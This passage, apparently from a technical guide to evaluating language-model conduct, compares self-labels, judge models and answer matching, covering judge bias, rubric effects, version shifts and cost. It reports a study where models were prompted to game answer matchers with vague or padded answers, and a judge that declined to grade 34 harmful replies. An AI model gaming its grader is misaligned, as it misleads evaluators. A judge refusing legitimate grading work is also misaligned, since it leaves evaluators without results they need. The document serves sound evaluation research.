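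Few users would add such rules to a question about a holiday. The researchers compare their prompt to a user who insists on a clear answer, and the results are best read as what a model recommends when pressed. They don't show how often it would normally hedge, ask about the user's savings or suggest looking for a refundable ticket. In the triage study, about 60% of free-text answers made more urgent care conditional on something the model didn't know, so a rule against hedging can remove much of a model's usual behavior.

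The researchers considered judging unrestricted replies instead. They found that a noncommittal reply often still leans toward one action, but this lean is hard to detect automatically and reliably. An evaluator could use two turns. In the first, the model replies freely and the judge records whether it commits to an action. In the second, a simulated user asks for a single recommendation. The landlord item doesn't need this, because asking a question first is already one of its categories.

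### Self-reports and recommendations

STAR also tests whether models' descriptions of themselves predict their advice. Each model rated its agreement with the statements from 1 to 7. The researchers compared these ratings with the model's recommendations in scenarios where fewer than 70% of people had agreed, so that an obviously right answer wouldn't decide the result.

Every model rated itself below 4 for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the scenarios. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a rating of 3 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage of impulsive recommendations, and a scenario's wording affects how attractive the impulsive action seems. Comparing models gives better evidence. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice. The relationship was also inconsistent within single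 models, and for several traits it was negative.

These results agree with the earlier evidence that models predict their own behavior poorly, but no model classified its own advice, so the results are not a test of self-labels.

### Comparing a free answer with a correct one

Judging is also easier when the judge has a correct answer to compare with the reply. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave models questions without the options. A second model, the matcher, then received the question, the free-form answer and the correct answer, and judged whether the two answers meant the same thing.

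The first test used difficult problems from MATH, a collection of mathematics questions whose free answers a program can grade reliably. The table shows how closely each method agreed with the program's grades for Qwen2.5-7B. Scott's π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Matching by a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
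| DeepSeek V3 judging without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| Tested model marks each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option, with no options in the prompt | 0.07 |

A tiny matcher given the correct answer did much better than a large judge without it, probably because comparing two answers is easier than solving the problem. The figure for multiple choice was low because picking the right option was a poor guide to whether the model could solve the problem unaided, not because the choices were graded wrongly. In 85% of the mismatches, the model picked the right option but gave a wrong free-form answer.

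The researchers then had people grade about 800 free answers on each of two other tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The best matchers agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other. Judges that weren't given the correct answer did worse, and over 80% of the strongest ones' errors were wrong answers they accepted. The people also graded by comparing each answer with the reference, because the questions covered so many specialist subjects. The result therefore shows that matchers apply a reference as people do, but it can't reveal a mistake in the reference.

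The evaluation method also changed the order of the models. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked higher with answer matching than with multiple choice, while R1-Distill Llama 70B and WizardLM 2 ranked lower. An evaluator looking for the model that answers users best could therefore pick the wrong one from multiple-choice scores.

A model might get undeserved credit from a matcher by giving several answers at once. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) prompted models to write vague, padded or contradictory answers, which generally lowered their scores. The main exception was a small matcher, Gemma-2-2B, which inflated scores and sometimes marked every answer in a set as correct.

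On GPQA-Diamond, vague answers turned a fail into a pass in at most 9% of cases when the matcher could only mark them "correct" or "incorrect". When it could give partial credit, they raised the score in 13% to 49% of cases. Part of that difference arises because any increase in partial credit counted as a success for the vague answer. But Khatore and colleagues also found that partial credit generally gave higher scores, which is a reason to prefer a few clear categories to a fine scale.

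### When there is no correct answer

Answer matching works only if the evaluator can write down a correct answer. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that had a single correct answer and were specific enough to answer without options. This filtering removed more than half of the questions and considerably reduced the share on law, psychology and history.

Questions of conduct often have no such answer. Two good letters to the landlord might not share a sentence, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the model should write the letter at all. Balepur and colleagues similarly consider multiple choice poorly suited to testing subjective matters.

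An evaluator can still give the judge descriptions of possible actions, as STAR does. The judge then only has to decide whether a letter contains a threat, not whether it should. Parts of a reply may also have a correct answer. If the model tells the tenant how much notice the landlord must give, a matcher can compare that figure with the period the law requires.

### Judges favour models like themselves

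Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges grade answers from 39 models without a reference answer. The judges gave higher scores to models whose answers to multiple-choice questions were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. This is partly because more accurate models tend to be more similar to a good judge, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy.

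A judge that makes the same factual errors as the model it grades will mark those errors correct. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

These were older models judging facts. Deciding whether a letter contains a threat depends less on factual knowledge, but a judge could still miss the same veiled threats as the tested model. Chandak and colleagues saw no sign that models used as matchers favoured their own answers.

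Asking the same judge several times doesn't help much. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that the smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with a majority vote of five, because it kept making the same mistakes. Different judges can also make the same mistakes, and combining diverse judges brought no improvement in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026).

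Many judges compare two replies and choose the better one, so the order of the replies can also bias their verdicts. MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when Yang and colleagues swapped the order. A judge that sorts one reply at a time into categories avoids this bias, although the order of the categories could still affect its verdicts.

### The rubric affects the result

A rubric is the written standard that a judge applies. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compared rubrics while keeping the judges and replies the same, and found that the rubric mattered more than the choice of judge. Irrelevant requirements in some rubrics made the judges stricter. An evaluator who adds "the letter should mention the tenancy agreement" to the landlord rubric could therefore lower every model's score even though the models behave the same way.

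Yet judges don't always follow the rubric's meaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test in which researchers reversed the criterion for 1,000 medical conversations and left the replies unchanged. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it reversed only 16.8% of the time with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. Some of these failures may come from badly reversed criteria, because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them and the researchers describe only a manual check of their quality. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), renumbering a scale without changing the descriptions of its levels also altered judges' scores. Named categories such as "letter_without_threat" avoid the numbering problem.

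A clearer rubric may make judges agree more with each other without making their grades more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the rubric increased agreement among judges but not their agreement with people. An evaluator therefore needs some human labels to check whether a revised rubric is better.

### When the judge model changes

Replacing a judge with a newer version can change the results even if the tested model stays the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three judges scored the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient than the old one. The new Gemma judge seemed stricter on specially chosen examples, but not clearly so on the full set.

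The new Mistral judge gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. Using its scores to select the best 30% would have changed 59% of the selection. The judge still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. It had mainly lost the ability to turn its findings into a useful score. This may not happen in tests of conduct, since the same judge still distinguished good from bad when it reviewed code. The result still suggests that a judge's answers to specific questions can remain useful when its overall scores don't.

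Evaluators can keep the judge from changing unnoticed by using a fixed version of it. If the developer is withdrawing that version, evaluators should have the old and new judges label the same stored replies before switching. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls on well-chosen examples are enough to identify the kind of change. An open-weight judge is safer because the evaluator can keep a copy.

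This problem is worse with self-labels, because the labeler changes with every model tested. A fixed judge can also treat models differently, but its version and instructions stay the same.

### When the judge refuses

A judge's own safety training can make it refuse to grade harmful replies. In SomaliBench, the judge declined to classify 34 of the 800 replies (4.25%), so Dahir labeled them by hand. Of these, 14 were refusals, 17 were unclear and 3 complied with the harmful request.

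Leaving these replies out would hardly have changed the overall refusal rates, but it would have removed three of the 30 Somali replies that complied. The replies a judge doesn't score may be the ones an evaluator most needs to count. Scores can also be missing for less sensitive material. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a content filter blocked one judge from scoring 3 of 1,498 items in a general helpfulness test.

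Dahir agreed with the judge on all 74 of the other replies he checked, but he warns against reading too much into this because most were easy to classify, only six complied, and he could see the judge's label while choosing his own. Hedged or partly compliant replies would probably have caused more disagreement.

### What 20,000 runs cost

Providers usually charge by the token, and they charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. Suppose a label takes 5 tokens, a reply takes 300, and a judge reads 600 tokens per run (the reply, the user's request and the rubric) and writes a 50-token verdict. These lengths are invented, and the table leaves out the first prompt, which all three formats need.

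| Format | Tested model writes | Judge reads | Judge writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 0.1 million tokens | none | none |
| Respond-then-label | 6.1 million | none | none |
| Open-ended grading | 6 million | 12 million | 1 million |

If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, and both models are priced the same, open-ended grading costs as much as writing 9.4 million tokens, which is 54% more than respond-then-label costs.

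The one-call version costs the equivalent of 6.1 million written tokens. If a second call makes the tested model read another 600 tokens per run, the cost rises to 8.5 million. Using a judge priced at a tenth of the tested model's rates would reduce the cost of open-ended grading to about 6.3 million, so a separate judge can be cheaper than a second call to the tested model.

Hidden reasoning can affect cost more than any of this. A reasoning model that generates 500 tokens before each label would write 10.1 million tokens in the label-only format instead of 0.1 million. Visible reasoning also adds tokens. Chandak and colleagues found that models wrote longer responses to multiple-choice questions than to the same questions without options, so answer matching cost no more overall than multiple choice.

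The STAR researchers spent about $1,000 on paid access to models, including access for early trials. The models' replies were two sentences long, which kept the cost down, and the researchers ran some of the smaller models on their own hardware.

### Choosing a format

| | Label-only | Respond-then-label | Open-ended grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | low, unless the deployed system also uses only a label | high with two calls; with one, the visible categories may change the reply | high, if the prompt adds no rules about the reply |
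| Cost | lowest, unless the model reasons first | mostly the reply | the reply plus the judge |
| Reproducibility | no judge needed, but option order and wording can change the label | anyone can recheck stored replies, but each tested model labels its own | anyone can rejudge stored replies, but needs the same judge version and rubric |
| Detail | one category | the full reply and one category | the full reply and answers to any questions in the rubric |
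| Main error | the label doesn't match what the model would write | the label doesn't match the reply | the judge misreads the reply or applies the rubric wrongly |

An evaluator can also combine self-labels with a judge. The tested model replies and labels its reply in all 20,000 runs, and a judge from a different model family labels a random sample of 1,000 replies without seeing the self-labels. With the lengths above, the judge reads 0.6 million tokens and writes 0.05 million. The judge can also answer questions about tone or unexpected advice in the sampled replies.

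People then read the replies on which the two labels disagree, and some of those on which they agree. Suppose the labels differ for 120 of the 1,000 replies, and people find that the self-label is wrong in 90 of them. They also read 100 of the 880 replies with matching labels and find that both labels are wrong in 5, which suggests about 44 such errors among the 880. The estimated error rate for self-labels is then

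$$\frac{90 + 44}{1000} = 13.4\%$$

An evaluator who read only the disagreements would have reported 9%. The estimate of 44 errors is rough, since finding 5 errors in 100 replies is consistent with a true total between about 14 and 99. Reading more of the replies with matching labels would narrow that range. The same human labels can also correct the share of each category, if they are weighted to account for the fraction of each kind of reply that people read.
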